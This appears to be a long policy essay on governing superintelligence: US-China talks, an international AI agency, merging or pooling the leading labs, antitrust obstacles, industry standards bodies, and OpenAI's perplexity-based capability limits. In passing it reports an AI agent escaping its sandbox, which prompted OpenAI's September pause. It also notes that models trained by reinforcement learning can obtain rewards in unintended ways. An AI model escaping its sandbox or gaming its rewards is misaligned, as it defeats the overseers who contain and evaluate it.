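The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could stifle the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

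The one concrete result concerned weapons: Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He presented this as separate from the race for AI supremacy, in which he wanted American labs to keep their lead (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It shows that the two can agree on a principle, but an agency would need them to agree on access, which is much harder.

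Chips are a further obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. Export controls may slow Chinese labs, but if they push China to build a separate chip industry, they will make it harder for an inspectorate to track chips from the factory.

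Beijing sounds friendlier to international rules, though it has given up little for them so far. Its new organisation is based in Shanghai, and the founding members that Xinhua names include Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan but not the United States. OpenAI wants China to join a body that Washington leads. China might accept that in return for access to chips or models, but it is hard to see why it would while Washington is tightening the controls.

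OpenAI seems to hope that Washington will gradually come to support a global framework. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that state laws would lead to a national standard and then to a US-led global framework. That sequence is plausible, but it could easily take longer than Altman's one-year deadline. The next chance for progress between national leaders is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

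### Is an agency worth wanting?

The case for an international agency starts with OpenAI's own argument that a lab which is cautious alone gets left behind. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape", and an agency could change those incentives by applying one rule to every frontier lab. Frontier AI still depends on large numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power, so inspectors would have something to find. An agency would also address Altman's objection to labs in San Francisco making the most important decisions alone.

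Critics worry that an inspector who understood OpenAI's training methods could pass them to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and that such a leak could not be undone. Supporters can reply that inspectors need not see everything. Monitoring devices could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model, and the IAEA has decades of experience in handling commercially sensitive information. This reply is sound in principle, but many of the devices don't exist yet, so the first inspectors would have to see more than OpenAI or the Pentagon would like.

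Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a country that thinks superintelligence will decide its future may accept sanctions in order to pursue it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Altman's July proposal would partly address this by reserving the technology for those who follow the rules. Losing access to chips and frontier models could hurt a country much sooner than a sanctions vote would. But the threat would have little force against a country that had its own chips and models, and China is working towards both. It would have almost no force against the United States. An agency could probably police smaller countries and companies without the full support of the American and Chinese governments, but it could not stop the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

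The third objection is that OpenAI would be helping to write rules that protect OpenAI. Inspections cost money, and a company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost more easily than a new one. Altman and colleagues tried to address this in 2023 by proposing to exempt everyone below the threshold, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents. The exemption protects small firms and most open-source projects, but not a challenger that reaches the threshold just as it becomes a serious competitor. A cap on capability could also freeze the current ranking of labs, with OpenAI near the top. The risk would be smaller if governments paid for the inspections and the labs had no vote on the threshold.

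Enforcement is the most serious of these objections. Better technology could ease the worry about secrecy, and careful drafting could limit the advantage to incumbents, but neither would make a government obey. This is a reason not to expect an agency soon, but a weaker reason not to ask for one, because governments are unlikely to create one that the companies oppose.

### What OpenAI would have to accept

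Inspectors would need access to the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, to records of what the chips had run, and to employees who could explain them. They would need this access even at inconvenient times, such as the weeks before a major release. The Next Web described independent verification as the part of such proposals the industry has resisted most consistently. OpenAI's support for "verifying compliance" would mean more if the company said who would do the verifying and whether it could refuse them entry.

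OpenAI would also have to report the size, timing and purpose of its largest training runs in advance, and report again if the plans changed. An agency that learned of a run only after it finished could punish the developer but not prevent the danger. Competitors would pay a great deal for this information. The agency could keep it confidential, but OpenAI would be trusting officials from many countries, possibly including China, with plans it now shares with few people outside the company.

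An order to halt would be the hardest commitment for OpenAI to accept. When OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, its own leaders decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. An agency with real powers could hear their case and overrule them. The agency might also order only OpenAI to halt, and Altman's remark about not losing ground leaves it unclear whether he would accept that.

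OpenAI could show which terms it would accept before any treaty exists, as Altman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that companies begin voluntarily. It could publish a commitment to admit inspectors, give notice of large training runs and obey an outside order to stop. The commitment would take effect only once Anthropic and Google had signed the same text, so signing first would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and its rivals would have to explain why they would not join.

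## What would merging the leading labs require?

A merger of the leading labs would need the consent of rivals who have spent years trying to beat OpenAI. It would probably also need a new law, because current US competition rules would very likely block the deal. A shared research institution would be easier to set up, since the labs could remain separate companies. It is also closer to what Demis Hassabis meant when he proposed the idea that Altman named after him.

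### Hassabis's idea and Altman's version

Hassabis described the idea at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other large AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. He said he had always dreamed that the best scientists would take the last steps to AGI together, perhaps in "an international CERN equivalent for AI". Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what people want from the technology. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright, who thought the answer was easy to give because nobody expects the other companies to agree.

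Hassabis was describing scientific cooperation during the final stage of the work. He did not ask companies to merge or say who would own the result. A year earlier, he had told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that cooperation in those last steps, between companies and researchers as well as between countries, kept him up at night.

Altman's version of Hassabis's idea adds a change in who controls the labs and a rule that new models go to the countries that cooperate. 虎嗅网 notes that it goes much further than Hassabis's recent proposals. In July 2026, Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That body would leave the labs separate.

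Hassabis himself doubts that the world is ready for a CERN for AI. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said of international rules, "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," and pointed to the record on climate. At Davos he said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless everyone agreed on minimum standards. The same reasoning applies to a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because it would leave out the Chinese labs.

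Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind and could not commit Google to the "Demis plan" even if he wanted to. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 he gave up the chief executive's title to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis still works on AGI strategy, so Pichai would presumably ask for his opinion. Accounts of Altman's talk disagree about Hassabis's job. The News International calls him chief executive of Google DeepMind and 虎嗅网 calls him its head, while 龙 comes closest by calling him its former head.

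### Three forms of the merger option

A full corporate merger would combine the labs under one leadership. The owners of each lab would exchange their shares for shares in the new company, so they would first have to agree on what each lab is worth. Those values depend heavily on which lab would otherwise reach superintelligence first. If three labs each believed they had a 50% chance of winning, each would want half of the combined company, and their demands would add up to 150%.

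A joint research institution would take over only the most advanced work. OpenAI would keep ChatGPT and its customers, but would stop training models above an agreed level of capability and send researchers and computing power to the institution instead. This is the form closest to Hassabis's idea, and most of the published proposals for a CERN for AI belong here, though they differ a great deal in ambition:

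- Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a public research institution that would work on making AI reliable and understandable, build some advanced systems and develop hardware. It would have its own teams and also fund outside researchers. Private labs could carry on as before.
- Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wants a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and grows. As described by Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, its members would build secure chips and data centres together, share safety research, and agree on a plan for taking AI well beyond human level.
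- The Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* quotes its supporters as wanting to take AGI "out of the hands of private firms".

Merging would be difficult for a commercial lab because its most advanced research soon becomes its product. If OpenAI handed over that research and got nothing back, it would be selling outdated models within a year or two. The institution would have to license its models to the member companies, which would argue about the terms.

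The loosest form of merger is a shared release body. The labs would keep training models separately but release them only through one organisation, which would decide when and in which countries each model came out. This would reduce the pressure to rush a release, but the labs would still race to train. It would also do nothing about accidents before release, such as the Hugging Face incident.

The summaries of Altman's talk don't show which form he would prefer, or whether he distinguished between sharing research and sharing releases.

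### How far the comparison with CERN goes

European governments founded CERN by treaty in 1954 to build particle accelerators that no single country could easily afford. About 25 member states now fund its budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Each state has one vote on the Council, which approves the research programme and the budget and appoints the director-general. Universities and institutes around the world build and run most of the detectors, and their scientists share the data.

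The treaty forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN can share its results because a new particle has no immediate commercial value and is not dangerous. The methods for training a frontier model are valuable and dangerous, so a CERN for AI would have to keep its central results secret. Altman's version would withhold the models too, at least from countries that do not cooperate.

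Unlike CERN, which began with an empty site, a merger would also involve companies that already have owners. Alphabet's directors would want payment for DeepMind because they have duties to Alphabet's shareholders. Jeff Dean cited a related constraint when he left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to found a public benefit corporation. According to Nolan, he said that working outside a public company made it easier to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

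Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, roughly a hundred times CERN's annual budget. Even if OpenAI spends only a fraction of it, governments would have to pay far more than they ever have for physics or leave much of the funding to the companies. Chatham House says a CERN-like body would need secure long-term funding, its own data centres, and staff to manage relations with commercial labs and national governments.

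Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, may be a better model than CERN. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up under a 1970 treaty. It sells its product commercially, keeps its technology secret and answers to a committee of the three governments. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A joint AI institution would hold the secrets of several labs in one place, and would need better security than Urenco had then.

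### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Since 2018, OpenAI's Charter has committed it to something that resembles a merger. If a safety-minded rival comes close to reaching AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and assist it instead. It made this promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

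Some forecasts already put the industry inside that window. At Davos, Anthropic's Dario Amodei stood by his prediction that AI would match Nobel laureates across many fields in 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. But the clause applies only if the other project gets there "before we do". OpenAI can avoid it by believing that it is level or ahead, and Altman reportedly expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. The rival must also be "value-aligned", and if Altman's remark about the "Eliezer plan" was a jab at Anthropic, he seems unlikely to say Anthropic qualifies.

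Whether OpenAI still considers itself bound is less clear. Its new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), do not mention the Charter, so they neither repeat nor withdraw the promise to step aside for a safer project. Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding from this omission that OpenAI would no longer do so. OpenAI also promises in the document to be open about when and why its principles change, and it has not announced that it dropped the clause. The reorganisation of October 2025 also left the Charter in place.

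The clause seems to be formally in force, but in practice Altman has replaced it with something milder. *Our principles* expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. A joint research institution would fit that description well. OpenAI could meet that expectation without giving up its own models.

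### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

OpenAI's board has considered a merger with Anthropic before. On 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, The Information reported that directors had approached Amodei about combining the two companies and about replacing Altman as chief executive. Amodei turned down both ideas.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, gave more detail when he testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He did not know which side had made first contact, but he recalled that the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of the combined company. He said he was unhappy about it and the other directors were more supportive. By his account, the talks soon ended, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

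The episode shows that OpenAI's nonprofit board could open merger talks within days and without its chief executive. But it is a poor guide to how talks would go in 2027. The directors were looking for someone to run a company whose staff were threatening to leave, and they offered Anthropic control. Altman would be negotiating from a much stronger position, and he is unlikely to offer to let Amodei replace him.

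### Competition law

In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The labs would have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing a deal, and either agency could ask a court to stop it.

Both agencies begin by measuring how concentrated the market is. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that three labs have 40%, 30% and 20% of the market and a fourth has 10%. The index is:

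40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the three largest merge, one company has 90% and the other still has 10%:

90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200

In February 2025 the agencies decided to keep the 2023 merger guidelines, under which they presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. This deal would raise it by 5,200. Even a merger of the two smallest companies in the example would raise it by 400, so the agencies would presume that a merger between any two of the companies is illegal.

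The companies could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the market also includes Chinese models that anyone can download, which would make their shares smaller. A safety argument would probably be less successful. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. That case concerned an agreement between competitors, not a merger, but labs that wanted to merge because competition is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

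Labs that stay separate face another law, the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint slowdown could violate it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled by promising not to make such agreements. The labs would have better motives than the carmakers, but they too would be agreeing to develop a technology more slowly. A shared release body might carry the most legal risk, since it would let competitors decide together when to sell their products and to whom.

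The Charter's clause has a similar problem. OpenAI is free to stop competing, but if it negotiates its withdrawal with the rival that benefits, the two have made an agreement not to compete.

In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its development, possibly together with other labs. Free Press Journal reported that the company had asked members of Congress whether organising such a slowdown would be legal. US antitrust agencies had made that question harder to answer in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

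There are several ways around these laws, suited to different forms of the merger option. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress broadened in 1993, protects joint research ventures. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and members that notify the government are liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The Act would help a joint research institution, but it doesn't grant immunity or cover agreements about selling the results.

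The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims over agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, if the attorney general finds that the purpose can't be achieved in a way that restricts competition less. Officials could perhaps use it for a slowdown or a shared release body, but the act has no provision for permanent mergers.

A full merger would almost certainly need Congress to pass a law exempting it from antitrust rules. Congress passed a similar exemption in 1966 so that the two professional American football leagues could merge. But an American law would not bind competition authorities in Europe or China.

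The labs can jointly ask the government for an antitrust exemption, because US law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

### Would one institution be safer than several?

The main argument for merging is that it would end the race among the labs that joined. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions and the first to finish wins. They found that having more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. A merger would reduce both. It would also let the labs' safety researchers work with one another's models and share what they learn about failures, which they now often discover separately.

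In the same model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners. A shared release body would tell every lab how far its rivals had got while leaving them in competition, which could be worse than the present arrangement if the model is right. A full merger would avoid this problem, as would a joint research institution that did all the frontier work.

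The main argument against merging is that whoever ran the merged institution would have enormous power and no competitor to check it. Altman has often made this argument himself. *Our principles* promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", and Euronews quotes him on the need "for no one to have the ring", an allusion to Tolkien's ring of power. Altman and Pachocki did not want to see power concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. If Altman backed a full merger, he would have to explain why this concentration of power was acceptable when the others were not.

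Supporters of a CERN for AI answer that more people would share control. Brundage's coalition would keep admitting companies and countries, and Chatham House thinks a CERN-like body could involve researchers from countries that lack computing power. These are good reasons to prefer an international institution to a merged company. But a seat on the council gives a member little control if the institution's staff understand the AI and the council does not. OpenAI's nonprofit directors already have this problem overseeing one lab.

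A merged lab's founding promises may not last. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis got Google to pledge never to use the lab's AI for military purposes. Perrigo notes that the pledge is gone and that Google now sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces. Hassabis defends the change by saying the world has become more dangerous, and the leaders of a merged lab could give the same reason for abandoning their own limits.

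In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively argued against combining Western efforts, mainly because doing so would concentrate power. They also doubted that a combined project would reduce racing overall, since China might speed up in response. Supporters of MAGIC propose making rival projects illegal everywhere, but to enforce that ban, governments would also need most of what the agency option includes.

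A full merger is hard to recommend because combining the labs would create legal and political problems, and governments would still have to police everyone who stayed out. A joint institution that did only safety research would achieve less, but it would concentrate little power and could start under existing law.

### Would the rivals agree?

Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic have not improved much since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without their rivalry. In February 2026, as OpenAI was bringing adverts to ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking advertising in AI chatbots. Altman called Anthropic's adverts dishonest. Later that month, India's prime minister had the technology leaders on stage at a summit join hands, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, did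 not take each other's hands.

OpenAI's history with Google is not much friendlier. Its founders started it partly as a counterweight to DeepMind. In a 2017 email released in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and mentioned Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one. 虎嗅网 asks whether OpenAI would accept a joint institution led by Google, or Google one led by OpenAI, and this history suggests that neither would.

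The three labs do cooperate on smaller things. Amodei and Hassabis both called for international cooperation on safety standards at Davos, and their companies are working with OpenAI on an industry standards body. But 龙 reports that they could not agree on whether that body should test models itself or leave the testing to others. Companies that still disagree about this are a long way from sharing their research, let alone their ownership.

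Each lab's willingness to merge also depends on its position in the race. A lab falling behind has the most to gain from a merger and the leader has the least, so an offer from any lab might look like an admission of weakness. Altman's insistence on not losing ground suggests he wants OpenAI to negotiate as the leader. Investors, whose returns depend on growth, would also push all three labs not to lose ground.

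A serious accident could change this, especially if it frightened the labs' leaders. A government threat to take control of the technology could too. Without such a shock, OpenAI could endorse the merger option by October 2027 and find no other lab willing to merge.

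## What would OpenAI do if it backed neither?

If OpenAI backed neither an agency nor a merger, it could either keep competing under industry standards and national rules, roughly as it does now, or try to get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, which is the single-company option that Altman called terrible. The first is much more likely, and OpenAI has already published a good deal about what it would involve. So far, those plans rely almost entirely on the labs' consent.

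### What Yudkowsky meant by burning GPUs

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, discusses the idea that Altman borrowed. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so Yudkowsky expected that two years after one developer could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others could too. A developer that made its own AI safe would only delay the danger briefly unless it used that AI to stop the others. He called such a step a "pivotal act".

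His usual example was burning all GPUs. In the same passage he said he did not advocate it and nobody should want to use a powerful AI this way, because hunting down every chip would be needlessly hard to do safely. He offered it as "a mild overestimate" of how much power a real pivotal act would take, and expected the real ones to be politically unmentionable. He also argued that no AI weak enough to be obviously safe could carry out such an act, so the developer would have to trust a very powerful system with a drastic task.

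Yudkowsky has since argued for something quite different, calling in Time in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking chips and enforcing the ban. This is closer to Altman's first path than to the one Altman named after Yudkowsky.

In Altman's version, the leading company uses money instead of the drastic act. It could sign long contracts for chips, electricity and data centres at prices nobody else could pay, or buy the suppliers, and each purchase might be legal. It also would not need a catastrophe to justify its actions. It could shut out its rivals for profit and call this a safety measure.

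### How a company could drift there

OpenAI could end up dominating the industry without choosing to. Better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips speed up research on the next model, especially once AI does much of that research. Small differences in growth then compound. If two labs start equal and one grows by 10% a month while the other grows by 7%, the faster one will be nearly twice as large after two years. The faster lab's directors would have approved many contracts in that time, perhaps without ever voting on whether to dominate.

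The motives for each step could also be respectable. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to buy computing power before they do. After a rival's accident, the lab might think it irresponsible to leave that rival any spare capacity. Altman's rejection of the single-company option does little to prevent this, because he rejected only a deliberate plan.

There are obstacles, though. Google designs its own AI chips, so OpenAI could not cut it off just by outbidding it for Nvidia's. China is building a separate supply of chips. Governments would probably step in before one company controlled most of the world's computing power. The cost of building a given system also keeps falling, so a rival could do more with whatever chips it had left. Recursive self-improvement would probably have to work very well, and quite suddenly, for money alone to overcome these obstacles.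 It seems more likely that two or three companies would gradually pull ahead of everyone else.

### Industry standards and outside assessors

The alternative is to compete under common rules. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. According to 虎嗅网, labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Formal requirements for deployment might follow once the system matured.

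Copying FINRA would take more than this voluntary start. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, but US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and an expelled firm can't do business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. An AI version would need Congress to make membership compulsory and appoint a supervisor. Until then, it would be a testing service that labs could decline to use.

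OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a body along these lines, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 龙, it would support independent evaluators who work inside each developer and check that it follows its safety practices. It would also set rules for reporting safety and security incidents.

The founders disagree about whether the Authority should also test the models itself. If it did, every lab would face the same tests, and the Authority could afford expertise and equipment that small evaluators cannot. But the three companies would be setting and paying for tests that they had to pass. 虎嗅网 raises this concern, and also asks where outside testers would get their money, computing power and access.

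Outside testers would also have a conflict of interest if each lab could choose its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. The Authority could avoid the worst problems of both arrangements by collecting the money from the labs and assigning the testers itself. The labs would still have to let testers they had not chosen examine unreleased models, which may be part of what they disagree about.

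OpenAI has not waited for the Authority. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced in mid-November agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor inside the company can see things that someone testing a finished model cannot, such as whether a documented safeguard is actually in place. However, OpenAI chose all four assessors, and a right to publish is much weaker than a right to stop a training run. METR's findings will be especially interesting because one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the end of September had been METR's technical contact there. Anthropic plans to propose a policy by 15 December on what embedded evaluators may see and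 how to protect their independence.

### What Washington has set up

National rules are even less developed than the industry's own. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House unveiled an executive order the same day, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

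Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

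Trump did not say what powers the force would have. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) says its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States leads in AI, and found no details of any oversight. The Information wrote that the administration was setting up its first system for policing superintelligence developers, which may refer to the force, the accord, the executive order or all three. Since the accord is voluntary and the force has no stated powers, "policing" is too strong a word for either.

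The choice of Clayton may still matter. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and supervised FINRA, the body that Hassabis wants to copy. He will know how FINRA works if the administration decides to give an industry authority some legal force, though there is no sign yet that it has decided to.

### The September slowdown

With so little outside pressure, any slowdown has had to come from the labs. In the second week of September, Altman raised a possible joint slowdown with his staff and acknowledged that some labs might refuse to take part. Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, describes growing unease among AI researchers at the time. That week Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

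OpenAI's own pause came the same month, after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox. The company later said the pause had hurt it competitively. That is plausible, since a pause delays releases and leaves expensive equipment idle, but outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was. OpenAI could have used some of the idle chips to serve customers or for other research.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had already paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work on securing the company's research environments and monitoring the reasoning that models write down as they work. The published accounts don't make clear whether training had fully resumed before the September pause, so these may have been two pauses or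 one interrupted one.

Anthropic has slowed down too. On 30 November, Amodei said the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Landymore, the delay was not a response to a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

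Both companies can evidently tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but Altman's remark about not losing ground suggests that OpenAI would not accept a much longer one alone.

### The proposal of 30 November

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, their proposal for shared limits on capability and proof of safeguards at each threshold. The limits would be "evolving", meaning they could rise as safety and security techniques improved and as people became more capable.

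The limits on intelligence are the more unusual idea. Most safety policies restrict AI because it might pursue the wrong goals, but Altman and Brockman would restrict even a perfectly aligned system. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If nobody can follow the reasons for an AI's advice, people may keep the formal right to refuse it but have no good basis for doing so.

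Holding back a safe system would also hold back any treatments or discoveries it might have produced. OpenAI's leaders accept some of that loss, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, described the proposal in a commentary on OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This seems too harsh on the demand for safeguards, which could stop a lab that had none to show. But it is a fair criticism of the limits themselves for now, since a limit that rises whenever developers feel more confident may never hold anyone back.

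### How perplexity works

To measure how close a lab is to a limit, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave the correct first token a probability of 0.5 and the correct second token a probability of 0.125. The loss is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss:

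loss = (0.693 + 2.079) / 2 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.916 and a perplexity of 2.5. A perfect model would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki argued for this measure on 22 November and released OpenAI's own scores, which the company had kept private. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of them as losses. The last column below converts these to perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

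| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Limiting perplexity also has an advantage over limiting computing power, because perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods that need no extra chips. A METR staff member made much the same point in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

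### Why perplexity is not enough

The most serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, and much recent progress has come from this stage. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although they are almost three years apart, so a limit on perplexity would have captured little of the progress between them.

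Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same objection on 4 December, citing two other OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan argued that if labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). The danger is plausible because a model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its designers did not intend.

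Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, and Anthropic uses its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict. Even on the same passage, the average loss per token depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1.8 on a passage. If one divides it into two tokens and the other into three, their average losses will be 0.9 and 0.6, although they predicted the passage equally well.

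Labs could solve this second problem by dividing the total by the number of characters. They would need a common test to solve the first problem, and somebody would have to keep the test secret, because a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly good score.

Finally, nobody knows in advance what a given score means. Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's graph that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point. A lab might cross a threshold before it discovers what that threshold should have prevented. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

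Perplexity would still be useful as an early warning that pretraining was speeding up. A limit based on it would also need direct tests of what models can do after all their training, and probably a cap on reinforcement learning.

### The first limit, the inspector and the penalty

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. According to Constantin, they wanted it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is sensible but doesn't give the number that would determine which lab has to stop first. OpenAI has already reached losses below 0.8, so on its own scale a limit of 0.8 would apply immediately, while a limit of 0.7 would leave it room to continue. A lab further behind might prefer the stricter limit of 0.8 for reasons that have little to do with safety.

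They also named nobody to check the scores. Kaplan suggested embedding assessors in the labs, and OpenAI already has some. An embedded assessor could bring text that no model had seen, run the test on OpenAI's computers and publish the result. OpenAI's four assessors could try this soon if their agreements allowed it, and it would be a much better check than each lab scoring itself on private code.

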